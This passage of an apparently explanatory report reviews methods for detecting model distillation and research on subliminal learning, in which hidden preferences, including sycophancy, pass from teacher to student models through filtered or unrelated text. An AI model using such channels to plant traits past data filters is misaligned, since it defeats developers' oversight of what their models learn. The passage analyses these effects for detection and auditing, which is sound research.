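| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (no thinking) | 79.1 | 79.9 | 94.0 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 81.0 | 74.4 | 93.7 | 83.0 |
| Kimi-K2 (thinking) | 82.6 | 70.8 | 94.7 | 82.7 |
| GLM-4.6 | 80.4 | 71.9 | 88.7 | 80.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.9 | 74.6 | 88.0 | 79.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78.3 | 72.5 | 85.0 | 78.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.9 | 71.2 | 92.3 | 78.5 |
| Kimi-K2 (standard) | 70.2 | 73.3 | 90.4 | 77.9 |
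| GPT-5 | 71.3 | 69.4 | 87.7 | 76.1 |

The thinking version of Kimi-K2 matches Claude Sonnet 4.5's use of optional tools slightly more often than Anthropic's own Opus 4.1 does. Yang and colleagues call this directional behavioural inheritance.

The margins are too small to show that one model was trained on another's outputs. Kimi leads GLM-4.6 by 2.2 points on optional tools, but changing Kimi's sampling temperature, which controls how random its output is, moved its score by 4.5 points. ByteDance's Doubao 1.6 scored 76.9% at medium reasoning effort and 68.5% at high effort. The thinking and standard versions of Kimi-K2 differ by 12.4 points, more than the thinking version differs from GPT-5. Whatever makes Kimi's thinking version resemble Claude is either missing from the standard version or hidden by the different reasoning mode.

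The score also needs a correction for chance. If independent models each use an optional tool with probability *q*, two of them agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². For a tool that only one model in ten uses, that is 82%, nearly all of it from both models skipping the tool. Agreement of 82.6% could therefore be well above chance or close to it, depending on how popular the optional tools are. A CAPA-style correction, like the one for multiple-choice answers, would resolve this ambiguity, and so would counting only the unusual choices.

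High scores for reusing results mean even less. That measure uses cosine similarity to compare three numbers for each model: two rates between 0 and 1, and the length of the longest chain of dependent calls. The chain length dominates the score, so a model with rates of 0.5 and 0.3 and a chain of 4 scores 0.96 against one with rates of 0.9 and 0.1 and a chain of 2, although they behave quite differently.

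A closer comparison of Kimi, Claude and GPT-5 gives more dramatic results, but they may partly reflect how the optional tools were defined. On tasks both models in a pair solved, Kimi and Claude agreed on 66.1% of optional tools, GPT-5 and Claude on 19.6%, and Kimi and GPT-5 on 14.3%. These figures add up to 100%, as do the equivalent figures for tasks both models failed and for tasks only one solved. That would happen if Yang and colleagues defined the optional tools from these three models alone. When three models make a yes-or-no choice and don't all choose the same way, exactly one pair must match. The three figures then always average 33%, and extra agreement between Kimi and Claude lowers the other two.

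On tasks both solved, Kimi and Claude agree about twice as often as expected, using 33% as the baseline. On tasks both failed, they agree 35.5% of the time, less often than Kimi and GPT-5 do (38.7%). This contradicts the paper's statement that the pattern is stable across the settings.

**The choice of reference model** also makes the results harder to interpret. When GPT-5 replaced Claude as the reference, Kimi's average score fell by 5.8 points, as expected if Kimi had learned from Claude. But the scores of all eight models tested fell, and DeepSeek R1's fell by 7.7 points. Either most of the industry learned from Claude, or Claude makes more conventional choices than GPT-5.

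### A student with a known teacher

Yang and colleagues did check their measures on a case of real distillation. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B on 200 task records from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and measured its similarity to Claude and to DeepSeek R1, which had no part in the training:

| Measure | To Claude, before | To Claude, after | To R1, before | To R1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional tools | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
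| Order of calls | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Reuse of results | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Average | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.59 |

The average moved towards the teacher and away from the control. But a general measure of similarity between the models' sequences of calls rose by about as much for R1 (0.20) as for Claude (0.23), probably because the student got better at the tasks. So the new measures pick up something specific to the teacher.

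Qwen's agreement with Claude on optional tools, the measure on which Kimi stands out, rose by only 0.05. The contrast with the control, R1, is much clearer, since Qwen started 0.03 closer to R1 and finished 0.19 closer to Claude. An investigator should therefore look for a change relative to both an earlier version and an uninvolved model, and give little weight to a high score alone. The test also covered only one student and one teacher, and it used the same benchmark as the training, so it is weak grounds for accusing anybody.

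The software around a model can affect its choice of tools more than the model whose outputs it was trained on. On 14 tasks, GPT-5 and Claude agreed on 21% of optional tools in a plain setup and on 76% in OpenHands, an agent framework whose instructions include advice to combine actions. Outsiders can run these comparisons on closed models, but the comparisons are only fair if every model has the same tools and instructions.

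### Measuring the change from an earlier version

Statistical tests can use more of the evidence in each text. A language model gives a probability to every token, and its *loss* on a text is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, so higher probabilities mean a lower loss. Training on a teacher's writing should lower a student's loss on it, but every model also has a lower loss on simple writing. Choosing the candidate teacher with the lowest raw loss therefore tends to select the one with the plainest prose.

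Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, correct for this with an earlier version of the suspect. For each text *y* by a candidate teacher, they calculate how much the loss fell between versions:

$$f(y) = \ell_{\text{earlier}}(y) - \ell_{\text{later}}(y)$$

Suppose a suspect model's loss fell from 1.20 to 0.95 on model A's writing and from 0.80 to 0.75 on model B's. A is more likely to be the teacher because the loss fell more on its writing (0.25 against 0.05), even though the final loss is lower on B's.

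The researchers trained 24 students from four small base models, each on the outputs of one of three teachers, and kept the 19 that beat their base model on maths tests. They then tried to identify each student's teacher from four candidates, using questions that weren't in the training data. Raw loss identified the teacher for 29% of the students taught by Llama 3.3 70B and for none of the others, while the drop in loss identified it every time. In a separate experiment, training on 32 of the teacher's answers was enough for a correct identification.

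The test also ranked DeepSeek R1 first among ten candidate teachers for seven public models known to have trained on R1's outputs. An outsider can run the test on any suspected model that has open weights and a suitable earlier version, even if the possible teachers are closed, because it needs only text from the teachers.

**Hidden reasoning** is the biggest obstacle. R1 shows the reasoning it writes before an answer. When Rawat and colleagues used only its final answers, the test did not identify R1 as the teacher for any of the seven models. Many closed models hide their reasoning or show only a summary, so the test is weakest for the teachers that companies most often accuse others of copying. It could also pick the wrong teacher, because it is more likely to pick a candidate whose reasoning is visible.

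A poor choice of earlier version can also ruin the result. One student started as an instruction-trained Llama model and learned from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Accuracy for this student fell from 100% to 0% when the researchers used a Llama base model as the earlier version instead. The base model had not learned to follow instructions, so the comparison mixed the effects of instruction training with the teacher's influence. Unusual instructions to the teacher also cut accuracy in one set of students from 100% to 50%, but adding examples of the student's own writing to the prompts raised it to 75%.

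### When the true teacher may not be on the list

Picking the best match from four candidates assumes that one of them was the teacher. To test whether any distillation happened, Rawat and colleagues measure the margin between the top two candidates, because a real teacher should be well ahead of the runner-up. They learn a threshold from known cases and report distillation only if the margin is significantly above it on two sets of questions, with the same candidate ranked first both times.

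The threshold was tested on 76 cases, half with the true teacher among the candidates and half without. When the threshold came from other students of the same teachers, the margin was correct in 63 cases. When it came from other teachers, the margin was correct in 46, not far above the 38 expected from guessing. With the threshold from other teachers, the full procedure, including the significance test, also wrongly identified a substitute as the teacher for 5 of the 19 students.

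Some teachers leave much stronger traces than others. Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't write out long reasoning, left a trace so faint that the full procedure detected it in only one of its seven students. An investigator who suspects a particular company's model should therefore first distil that model into a few small students to learn how large a margin to expect.

Rawat and colleagues applied the method to some open questions. Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview before R1 came out, and its successor, QwQ-32B, in March 2025, two months after R1. Between the two versions, loss fell much more on R1's text than on any other candidate's. The versions suit the test well because they come from one family and R1 appeared between them, and the result makes it quite likely that QwQ-32B was trained partly on R1's outputs.

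The result for R1 itself is much harder to interpret. OpenAI's o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview both ranked near the top, but the comparison model was the much older DeepSeek-MoE-16B, which differed from R1 in many ways besides any distillation. R1's preference for unusual typographic characters common in o1's output measured 0.937 on the paper's scale, compared with 0.057 to 0.073 in four students that the researchers had trained on o1's outputs. R1's value is about 13 times the highest student value, which suggests that something besides distillation contributed, perhaps the outdated comparison model.

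The paper calls these cases preliminary. One of its researchers works at OpenAI, which helped fund the work and has accused DeepSeek of distillation. That is a reason for others to repeat the DeepSeek analysis, which they can do because the code and R1's weights are public.

### Training comparison models to get a p-value

Accusing a company of training on another model's outputs requires an estimate of the test's false positive rate. To get one, Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, trained models with and without another model's outputs. They fine-tuned 50 copies of Llama 3.2 3B on reasoning written by Qwen2.5-7B and another 50 on reference answers to the same kinds of questions. They call these *shadow models*.

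For each question, the test measures how well a model predicts the teacher's reasoning. The two groups of shadow models give two bell curves of scores for that question, one for distilled models and one for independent ones. If the suspect has score *g*ᵢ on question *i*, its total over all *N* questions is

$$\Lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{P(g_i \mid \text{distilled})}{P(g_i \mid \text{independent})}$$

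The p-value comes from the same formula as in the reordering test for weights, with the 50 independent shadow models in place of the shuffled copies. The lowest possible value is therefore 1/51, or about 0.02.

A single question provided only weak evidence. Given one score from a distilled model and one from an independent model, the test would rank them correctly 67% of the time. But 500 questions together separated the two groups perfectly. A 67% success rate corresponds to two bell curves centered about 0.63 standard deviations apart, and adding 500 independent scores would multiply that gap by √500, to about 14 standard deviations. Real scores from one model aren't independent, so the true gap is smaller, but it was still large enough to tell the groups apart.

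Paraphrasing the teacher's reasoning before training weakened the signal but did not hide it. Every suspect model trained on paraphrased text still had a p-value below 0.05, although that trial used only 20 shadow models of each kind, so the lowest possible value was 0.048.

The test's weakness is that its independent models were trained on reference answers, never on another model's reasoning. Suppose OpenAI accuses a model that was actually trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning. That model might predict OpenAI's reasoning better than any model trained on reference answers, just because it has learned how reasoning models write. The test would then produce a small p-value even though the accusation was wrong. Adding a third group of shadow models, trained on R1's reasoning, would guard against this.

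Chen and Du acknowledge other limits. Training 100 shadow models the size of a commercial assistant would be very expensive. The shadow models must also be trained with the suspect's training procedure, which an accuser rarely knows. The test questions must come from the suspect's training data, which is realistic only if the teacher's company has kept the suspect's queries. Outsiders don't have those logs and usually lack the means to train the shadow models.

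### Marks left in the teacher's text

A company can make its outputs easier to trace by adding a *watermark*, a statistical pattern that readers don't notice. A common design uses a secret key and the preceding words to split the vocabulary into two halves at each step, then makes the model slightly more likely to choose words from one half. Another model trained on enough of this text may pick up the same bias.

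Anyone with the key can test for it by counting how often the student picks words from the favoured half. In 10,000 separate word choices, an unrelated student should do so about 5,000 times, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × ½ × ½) = 50. A count of 5,200 or more, at least four standard deviations above the mean, would happen by chance about once in 30,000 tests. The tester should count each repeated phrase only once, since repeats aren't independent choices.

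Watermarks avoid the main problem with comparing style, which is that two companies may hire raters with the same taste. Neither shared taste nor the facts of the world would lead a model to prefer words chosen by another company's secret key. A positive result also shows the direction of copying, because only the teacher's system uses the key. It doesn't show intent, because the marked text could have reached the student through web pages or another model. A negative result is weak evidence that no copying occurred. Rawat and colleagues cite research in which later training weakened or removed watermarks, and a watermark can't help with outputs released before the company started using one.

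### What the teachers' companies report

A company that sells access to a model can see who sends it questions, how many they send, and whether thousands of accounts send similar ones. Those records can reveal large-scale collection of the model's outputs, even when it leaves no clear trace in a model trained on them.

Several companies have accused others of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. According to Desai and colleagues, Anthropic named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February 2026 and later added Zhipu and Alibaba. Chen and Du note that Google also reported a sharp rise in distillation attempts in February. The US National Security Agency and other agencies said in an advisory that Alibaba and MiniMax had distilled GPT-5.

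Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have a lot at stake in these accusations because they compete with the companies they accuse, some of which give away their models' weights. Claiming that a cheaper rival depends on copying makes the rival look less capable and strengthens the case for restricting it. The US government also has a stake because it is competing with China over AI. These interests don't make the accusations false, but they are a reason to have someone independent examine the underlying records.

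Desai and colleagues report that Elon Musk, testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. Musk owns xAI and had no obvious reason to invent an admission against it, so his statement is more credible than the same claim from OpenAI would be. It is also consistent with the style evidence, in which detectors mostly attributed Grok 4.7's texts to GPT, but "partly" doesn't specify how much distillation took place.

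Logs can show that somebody collected a model's answers, but it takes further evidence to link the accounts to a company and to show that the company trained on the answers. It might instead have used them to compare products or to grade its own model's work. Chen and Du's test could provide some of the evidence of training. An auditor could take the logged questions, check whether the suspect model predicts the logged answers better than comparison models do, and publish the p-value without publishing the logs.

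### Copying in the other direction, or from someone else

When two models' outputs are clearly linked, model B may have learned from A, A from B, or both from a third model. Release dates rule out some of these possibilities, but companies use models internally for months before release, and a later version of A may learn from an earlier version of B. If earlier versions of both models have public weights, an investigator can run the reference-based test in both directions. If B's loss on A's text drops sharply between versions while A's loss on B's text barely changes, B is more likely to have learned from A than the reverse.

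It is harder to rule out that two models both learned from a third. In Rawat and colleagues' test, GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model family, looked most similar to DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview. Rawat and colleagues point out that o1 may have influenced all of them, though it ranked low, because it hides its reasoning. They also note that GPT-OSS has no earlier version suitable for comparison. An investigator who had left o1 off the list of candidates might have concluded that OpenAI copied a Chinese competitor. Nobody has shown, also, which model the test would identify if one wrote the training answers and another reworded them.

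Web exposure differs from deliberate distillation mainly in quantity, which the sensitive tests measure poorly. Since 32 answers were enough to identify a teacher when the student had trained on nothing else, a positive result doesn't imply that a company collected millions of them. The controlled experiments haven't established how much stray chatbot text would produce the same signal when mixed into trillions of other tokens. Developers could find out by measuring how much of their crawled text consists of other assistants' answers, removing those answers and retraining a small model. An outsider could try the same with an open training set.

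Even when one model was trained on another's outputs, that training may not have caused their agreement. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, Qwen's average similarity to Claude was 0.59 before it trained on Claude's task records and 0.72 afterwards. Distillation therefore accounted for 0.13 of the final 0.72, or 18%. The rest came from whatever the two models had in common beforehand, including the demands of the tasks and the way the score works. The proportion would be different for jokes, errors or opinions, and copying can transfer preferences not mentioned in the teacher's text, so each kind of agreement needs to be measured separately before and after training.

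For text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, that comparison would require the companies' help. Outsiders could at most compare the two models' style and look for further shared errors, but either shared weights or distillation could produce both. Google could supply text-unicorn's answers, and Writer could measure palmyra's loss on them before and after each stage of training. If the 99.87% match on wrong answers appeared only after a stage that used Google's outputs, distillation would explain it. If the match was present at the first checkpoint, investigators would have to examine the documents both models were trained on.

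## Preferences that pass through unrelated generated text

Training on another model's outputs can pass on a preference that those outputs never mention. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. So if a model likes cats and an investigator finds nothing about cats in its training data, the investigator still can't conclude that the model developed this preference independently.

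Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers. The student is a fresh copy of the same model, without the instruction about cats. The researchers fine-tune it on about 10,000 of the remaining answers, then ask it what its favourite animal is, wording the question 50 different ways.

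The effect can be very strong. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), a student model trained on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that preferred cats named the cat in 87% of its answers. More complex traits can also pass through numbers. In *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), a teacher was trained to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Students trained to match the teacher's probabilities on number sequences answered in French on 23.5% of such prompts, and never when the name was male or absent.

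### Why the same starting weights would matter

Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical argument for the case in which the teacher and student start from the same weights. In simplified form, suppose that learning a trait changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. For any prompt, let *J* be the matrix that records how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. If the student reduces the squared difference by gradient descent with learning rate η, its first step is

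$$\Delta_S = \eta\,J^{\top}J\Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_S\cdot\Delta = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompt is about. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same two weights, *a* and *b*, and training the teacher to prefer cats raises its *a* by 0.1. If the output on number prompts is 2*a* + *b*, the teacher's output is now 0.2 higher than the student's. Gradient descent closes that gap by raising the student's *a* by 0.08 and its *b* by 0.04. The student now has most of the teacher's change in *a* without any training on cats.

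A student with different starting weights has a different *J*, and its outputs differ from the teacher's for many reasons besides the trait, so the guarantee no longer holds. The first small step may still lean towards the teacher, because the argument shows that a common start is sufficient for this but not that it is necessary.

Early experiments suggested that this transfer might be limited to models that share a base model. Dubiński and colleagues report that, in experiments by Cloud and colleagues, a preference for owls passed between copies of one base model but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues found a similar pattern with a skill when they trained a Qwen model to count letters and then trained student models on its answers to unrelated instructions. A student from the same base model improved from 27.3% to as much as 59.8% accuracy. A student built from Nvidia's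 Nemotron scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for a control, although Nemotron reached 80.9% when trained on counting directly.

Feng and colleagues did find a little transfer between model families. They trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number sequences from a Qwen teacher that preferred cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57–80% of its answers, depending on the settings, while the Llama student did so in a few per cent. Before training, Llama hadn't named it once in 1,000 answers.

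### Transfer between separately trained models

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested which shared properties are necessary for preferences to pass between models by varying those properties separately. They used small base models whose training is public. The Pythia and PolyPythia models have 160 million weights and were trained on the same collection of text, the Pile. Some pairs have the same starting weights but were trained on the text in a different order, and others differ in both. The released models that were supposed to differ only in starting weights turned out not to, so the researchers retrained two. They also used OLMo models with about a billion weights, trained on three different collections of text.

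Each teacher learned its preference from 50 sentences such as "My favorite animal is the", completed with the chosen animal. It then wrote number sequences, and each student trained on 10,000 of them. A matching control student trained on numbers from the same model without the implanted preference. The researchers measured the probability each student gave the animal's name as the next word in similar new sentences.

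They repeated this with many training settings, usually ten for the teacher and 30 to 56 for the student, and counted *exceedances*, runs in which the student's probability was higher than that of every control for the same pair of models and the same animal. If the controls gave "dog" probabilities of 0.4%, 0.9% and 1.3%, a student at 1.5% would count, but a student at 1.2% would not, even if its own matched control was at 0.4%.

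Some runs will beat every control by luck. To estimate how many, Tang and colleagues randomly reassigned the label "control" 20,000 times among runs with the same student settings. When starting weights and data order both differed, 5,010 of 26,879 runs beat every control. Random labelling produced more than 586 such runs only 5% of the time.

| Teacher and student | Runs that exceeded every control | Median gain in those runs (points) | Median gain, dog only |
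|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 | 49.0 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 10.4 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 | not tested |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 | not tested |
| OLMo, different starting weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 | not tested |
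| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 | not tested |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo (different architectures) | 14% | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Every kind of pair had far more exceedances than expected by chance, so transfer requires neither the same starting weights nor the same training text. But it was much weaker between different models.

The medians cover only the runs that exceeded every control, so they make the weak cases look stronger than they are. When Pythia models differed in both starting weights and data order, 81% of runs did not exceed every control, so the median gain of 0.8 percentage points describes only the other 19%. A gain of that size could raise an animal's probability from 1% to 1.8%, which would rarely change the model's favourite.

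For dogs, the median gain was 5.6 points between Pythia models that differed in both respects and 2.5 points between different architectures. The 0.8 figure combines four animals, so comparing it with the 2.5 for dogs doesn't show that preferences pass more easily between different architectures than between two Pythia models.

Sharing starting weights clearly helped in Pythia, but made no detectable difference in OLMo once the models had trained on different text. The OLMo pairs trained on different text are not fully independent, since all three collections draw heavily on Common Crawl. Their level of independence is closest to "different documents of the same kind".

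The *p*-values, all 0.00005 in these comparisons, overstate the certainty because the random labelling treats runs as independent, although dozens of students may have trained on one teacher's numbers. The controls also learned from a teacher that had not been fine-tuned, so part of a small gain might come from fine-tuning the teacher on anything. Tang and colleagues found that transfer in Pythia-160M was concentrated on the chosen animal, which makes this less likely. Controls whose teachers had learned to prefer a different animal would test this more directly for every pair.

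The experimental setup limits what the result shows about commercial models. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training on numbers, which made the students worse at ordinary text. The researchers also accepted teachers whose average loss on ordinary text had risen by as much as 3. A rise of 3 means the typical probability given to the correct next token fell about 20-fold (e³ ≈ 20). The OLMo students got worse by much less. The sweep shows that some combination of settings works, but not how often a developer would choose one. The researchers also implanted the preferences, for animals the models already ranked fairly high, so the results don't show how readily a commercial assistant's own preferences would spread.

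Transfer also depends on direction, because some models pass on preferences well but acquire them poorly, and others do the reverse. Finding no transfer from model A to model B therefore doesn't rule out transfer from B to A.

### How can numbers pass on a preference?

A teacher's preference may change how often it writes certain numbers. Tang and colleagues tested this by counting the first number in each of the teacher's answers, then building new sequences by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. The new sequences had none of the original order or connection to the prompt. They still produced 40–92% of the original transfer in three Pythia models, but only 5–36% in four OLMo models.

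Earlier experiments, however, suggested that the order of the numbers matters. Tang and colleagues report that when Cloud and colleagues shuffled a teacher's numbers across all its answers, which preserves how often each number appears, transfer in GPT-4.1 nano fell sharply. Another group found the same in Qwen and Gemma. Those models are larger and had been trained to follow instructions, so the signal in such models may depend more on the order of the numbers.

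Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked inside the models instead. A *steering vector* is a list of numbers that, when added to a model's internal representations, pushes its behaviour in a particular direction. They calculated one for the teacher by averaging the change that the instruction to love cats makes to its representation *h* of each prompt *x*:

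$$v = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(\text{cat instruction}, x) - h(\text{neutral instruction}, x)\big]$$

Fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's representations in much the same direction. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost no preference passed to the student, so the vector can account for most of the effect in their setup. This may also explain why transfer is usually weaker between different models, since each model represents "cat" in its own way. OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting numbers written by Qwen.

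A single vector probably isn't the whole explanation. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) found that students copied the vector when the researchers had added one directly to the teacher, but not when the teacher had received an instruction. Dubiński and colleagues also found a trait that a vector reproduced only in part. They taught a teacher to imitate a small random network, then compared its student with a vector optimised for the same task. On familiar kinds of input, the two explained 38% and 39% of the variation in the network's outputs. When the researchers added 0.5 to every input, the student explained 29% and the vector only 11%.

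Hadley and Gultepe argue that the link between an animal and its numbers is an accident of the weights. They added random noise to a model's weights before using it as both teacher and student, and transfer became 1.9 times stronger in Gemma and 1.3 times stronger in Llama. The noise should have weakened meaningful associations, such as cats having nine lives. But accidents specific to one set of weights can't easily explain transfer between models that started separately. Some of the links may come from human writing that both models learned from, though nobody has shown which ones.

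### When an experiment finds no transfer

Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile effect of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights instead of the weights themselves. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Feng and colleagues got almost the same result with 25,800 number sequences: a fully fine-tuned student named the cat only 3% of the time. But with 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning passed on the preference strongly. So LoRA isn't necessary, but it greatly reduces the amount of data needed.

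Researchers have disagreed in the same way about the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes. Blank and colleagues argued that transfer needs an adaptive optimiser, which scales the step for each weight separately. Nief, Feng, Tang and their colleagues all obtained transfer with plain gradient descent. An experiment that finds no transfer may therefore have used too little data or an unsuitable learning rate, so it is weak evidence that a student is independent of its teacher.

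The system prompt used in testing also affects how strongly the student shows the teacher's preference. Nief and colleagues used Qwen's standard system prompt when they fine-tuned a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher model that preferred wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same prompt, but in 12.9% with an empty prompt, not far above the 8.9% before training. An outsider testing a closed assistant usually doesn't know which prompts the developer used in training.

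The student may also acquire a related preference. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), Zhao and Zhong tested 30 traits in each of 30 setups, with teacher and student always from the same model. In 75.3% of cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that liked emerald could increase a student's preference for green more than for emerald. An investigator should therefore compare a range of related preferences.

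### Why filtering doesn't make a student independent

A student model may have acquired a trait from its teacher even if every mention of the trait was removed from the teacher-written training data. Traits are harder to remove from ordinary prose than from lists of numbers. In an experiment known as phantom transfer, a teacher with a hidden preference answers everyday questions, and a filter removes the answers that refer to the preference. Students trained on the remaining answers can still acquire the preference, even if they belong to other model families.

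Faint traces in the wording seem to explain at least part of this. Feng and colleagues examined filtered text from a teacher that favoured Catholicism and found words such as "grace" and "reverence" in about one answer in 200. A different AI judge rejected about half of a sample of the answers with such words, but only 2% of the others. In a small test, students trained on newly generated text filtered by this judge named Catholicism about half as often, though they still showed some of the preference.

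A model can also influence a student model by selecting its training data, without writing any of it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used a small OLMo model to select 25,000 pairs of answers from an existing set of 740,000. The selection favoured pairs whose preferred answer became more likely when the OLMo model was told to be sycophantic. Preference training on these pairs made several student models more sycophantic than training on a random selection did. Two developers who use the same model to filter data may therefore give their assistants a common tendency, even if people wrote every sentence.

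The danger is greater when a student can see the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Tang and colleagues trained students this way on ordinary text with the animal references removed, and transfer between different Pythia models was about as strong as within the same model. But the teacher's probabilities still included those for animal names. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, almost nothing passed from the smaller Pythia model to a larger one after the researchers excluded those names. Developers can get full probabilities from an open-weight teacher, but a company copying a rival's closed model usually gets only its text.

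These results make number sequences or similarly unrelated text an unlikely explanation for a strong preference shared by two assistants from different companies. When trained on the same teacher's numbers, students from the teacher's own base model gained more than students from other base models at every point measured in 70 of 72 Pythia comparisons and all 15 OLMo comparisons. Hidden transfer is much more plausible if the assistants share a base model, which is another reason to test for common weights first. Preferences could still pass between unlike models through ordinary prose, filtered data or shared probabilities.

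Retraining a small model without the suspected teacher's text, as in the test for stray chatbot answers, would check only the first of these routes. Developers would also have to leave out any data that the teacher selected or scored. Outsiders studying a closed assistant would need its developer to disclose which models wrote, filtered and judged the training data.

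## Estimating how much training text two models share

Two models with unrelated weights can agree because they trained on the same documents, even if neither learned from the other's outputs. The *data overlap* between two models is the portion of training text they share, including near-copies. Outsiders can measure it directly only when both developers have published their training data, which is rare. *Dolma* (2024) names a few models with public training data, such as Pythia, but notes that the most powerful open-weight models of the time, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen, were released without their data.

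### Counting overlap in public corpora

The simplest method turns each document into a *hash*, a short code calculated from its text, and looks for codes that occur in both collections. Changing a single comma changes the hash, so this method misses copies that two teams formatted differently. Comparing web addresses finds some of those copies, but a page's text may have changed between visits. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) used both methods on public corpora and reports that half of the unique documents in the RedPajama corpus originate from an older corpus, C4.

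MinHash is a common way to find near-copies. A program splits each document into overlapping runs of words, such as words 1–13 and 2–14. The similarity of two documents, *J*, is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs in the two combined. TokenPrint applies the same calculation to lists of tokens.

Comparing every pair among billions of documents would take too long, so the program gives each run of words a random number and keeps only the smallest number in each document. Two documents have the same smallest number with probability *J*, so repeating this a few hundred times gives a good estimate of *J* from a short list of numbers.

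*Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) measured near-copies in Arabic web corpora. C4 and CulturaX shared over 9 billion tokens, and FineWeb-2 and HPLT 2.0 shared over 5 billion. The first overlap is only partly the result of independent teams choosing the same pages, because CulturaX combines two existing corpora, one of them the multilingual version of C4. The paper treats such overlap as the result of independent choices.

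The amount of overlap also depends on what the investigator counts. Suppose corpora A and B each have ten different pages of five passages, and one page is in both. Counting each different page once, 10% of A's pages are also in B. Three other pages in A each quote a passage that is also in B, so B contains 8 of A's 50 passages, or 16%. A's pages state 20 different facts, and B's pages state 16 of them too, or 80%. If A contains 11 copies of the shared page and one copy of every other page, then 55% of A's pages are also in B when copies are counted.

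| Unit | Number in A | Also in B | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different pages | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Different passages | 50 | 8 | 16% |
| Different facts | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| Pages, counting every copy | 20 | 11 | 55% |

If B has only one copy of each page, the last figure is 10% from B's side.

The best unit for measuring shared text depends on the agreement being studied. Two models can learn the atoms joke from different pages, so counting shared pages would understate their common exposure to it. Even documents left out of a corpus share many phrases with it. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) examined documents held out of the Pile, Pythia's training collection. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in held-out Wikipedia articles also appeared in the training text, as did 76.9% of those in held-out code.

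Repetition makes a large difference in real corpora. *7B Fully Open Source Moxin-LLM/VLM* (2024) reports that SlimPajama was made by cutting 49.6% of the bytes from RedPajama, chiefly by removing duplicates. The same sentence can also appear far more often in one corpus than in another. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, counted exact copies of 747 sentences from six classic novels in the Pile and in OLMo-mix, the main training corpus of the OLMo 2 models. The two sets of counts had a rank correlation of only 0.15. One sentence from *Moby Dick* appeared about 100 times in OLMo-mix and about 10 in the Pile.

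Searching for phrases from a particular answer is a more useful way to investigate that answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) checks a model's answer against all 4.6 trillion tokens of its training data in about 4.5 seconds. It finds the longest word-for-word matches, then scores each one by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens. It keeps the matches with the lowest scores, which tend to be long and unusual, and shows the documents that contain them. For an answer of 458 tokens, it keeps 23 matches. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) uses the same approach and also labels whether a document contains the whole answer or only part of it. With two fully open models, an investigator could search both corpora for phrases that the models' answers share.

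### Common sources and model-written web text

*Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) lists Common Crawl, Wikipedia, research papers and code among the sources of both the Pile and Dolma, OLMo's original training corpus. Nik Khah's novels show that the Pile and OLMo-mix also share books. OpenAI and Anthropic name Common Crawl as a source too, but outsiders can't compare the documents they trained on.

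A shared source doesn't guarantee much shared text, because developers filter what they download. One filtering step for DCLM-Baseline, a public dataset, kept only the top 10% of documents. Two developers who each kept a random 10% of the same crawl would share only about 10% of their documents, but they would share nearly all of them if they used the same quality filter.

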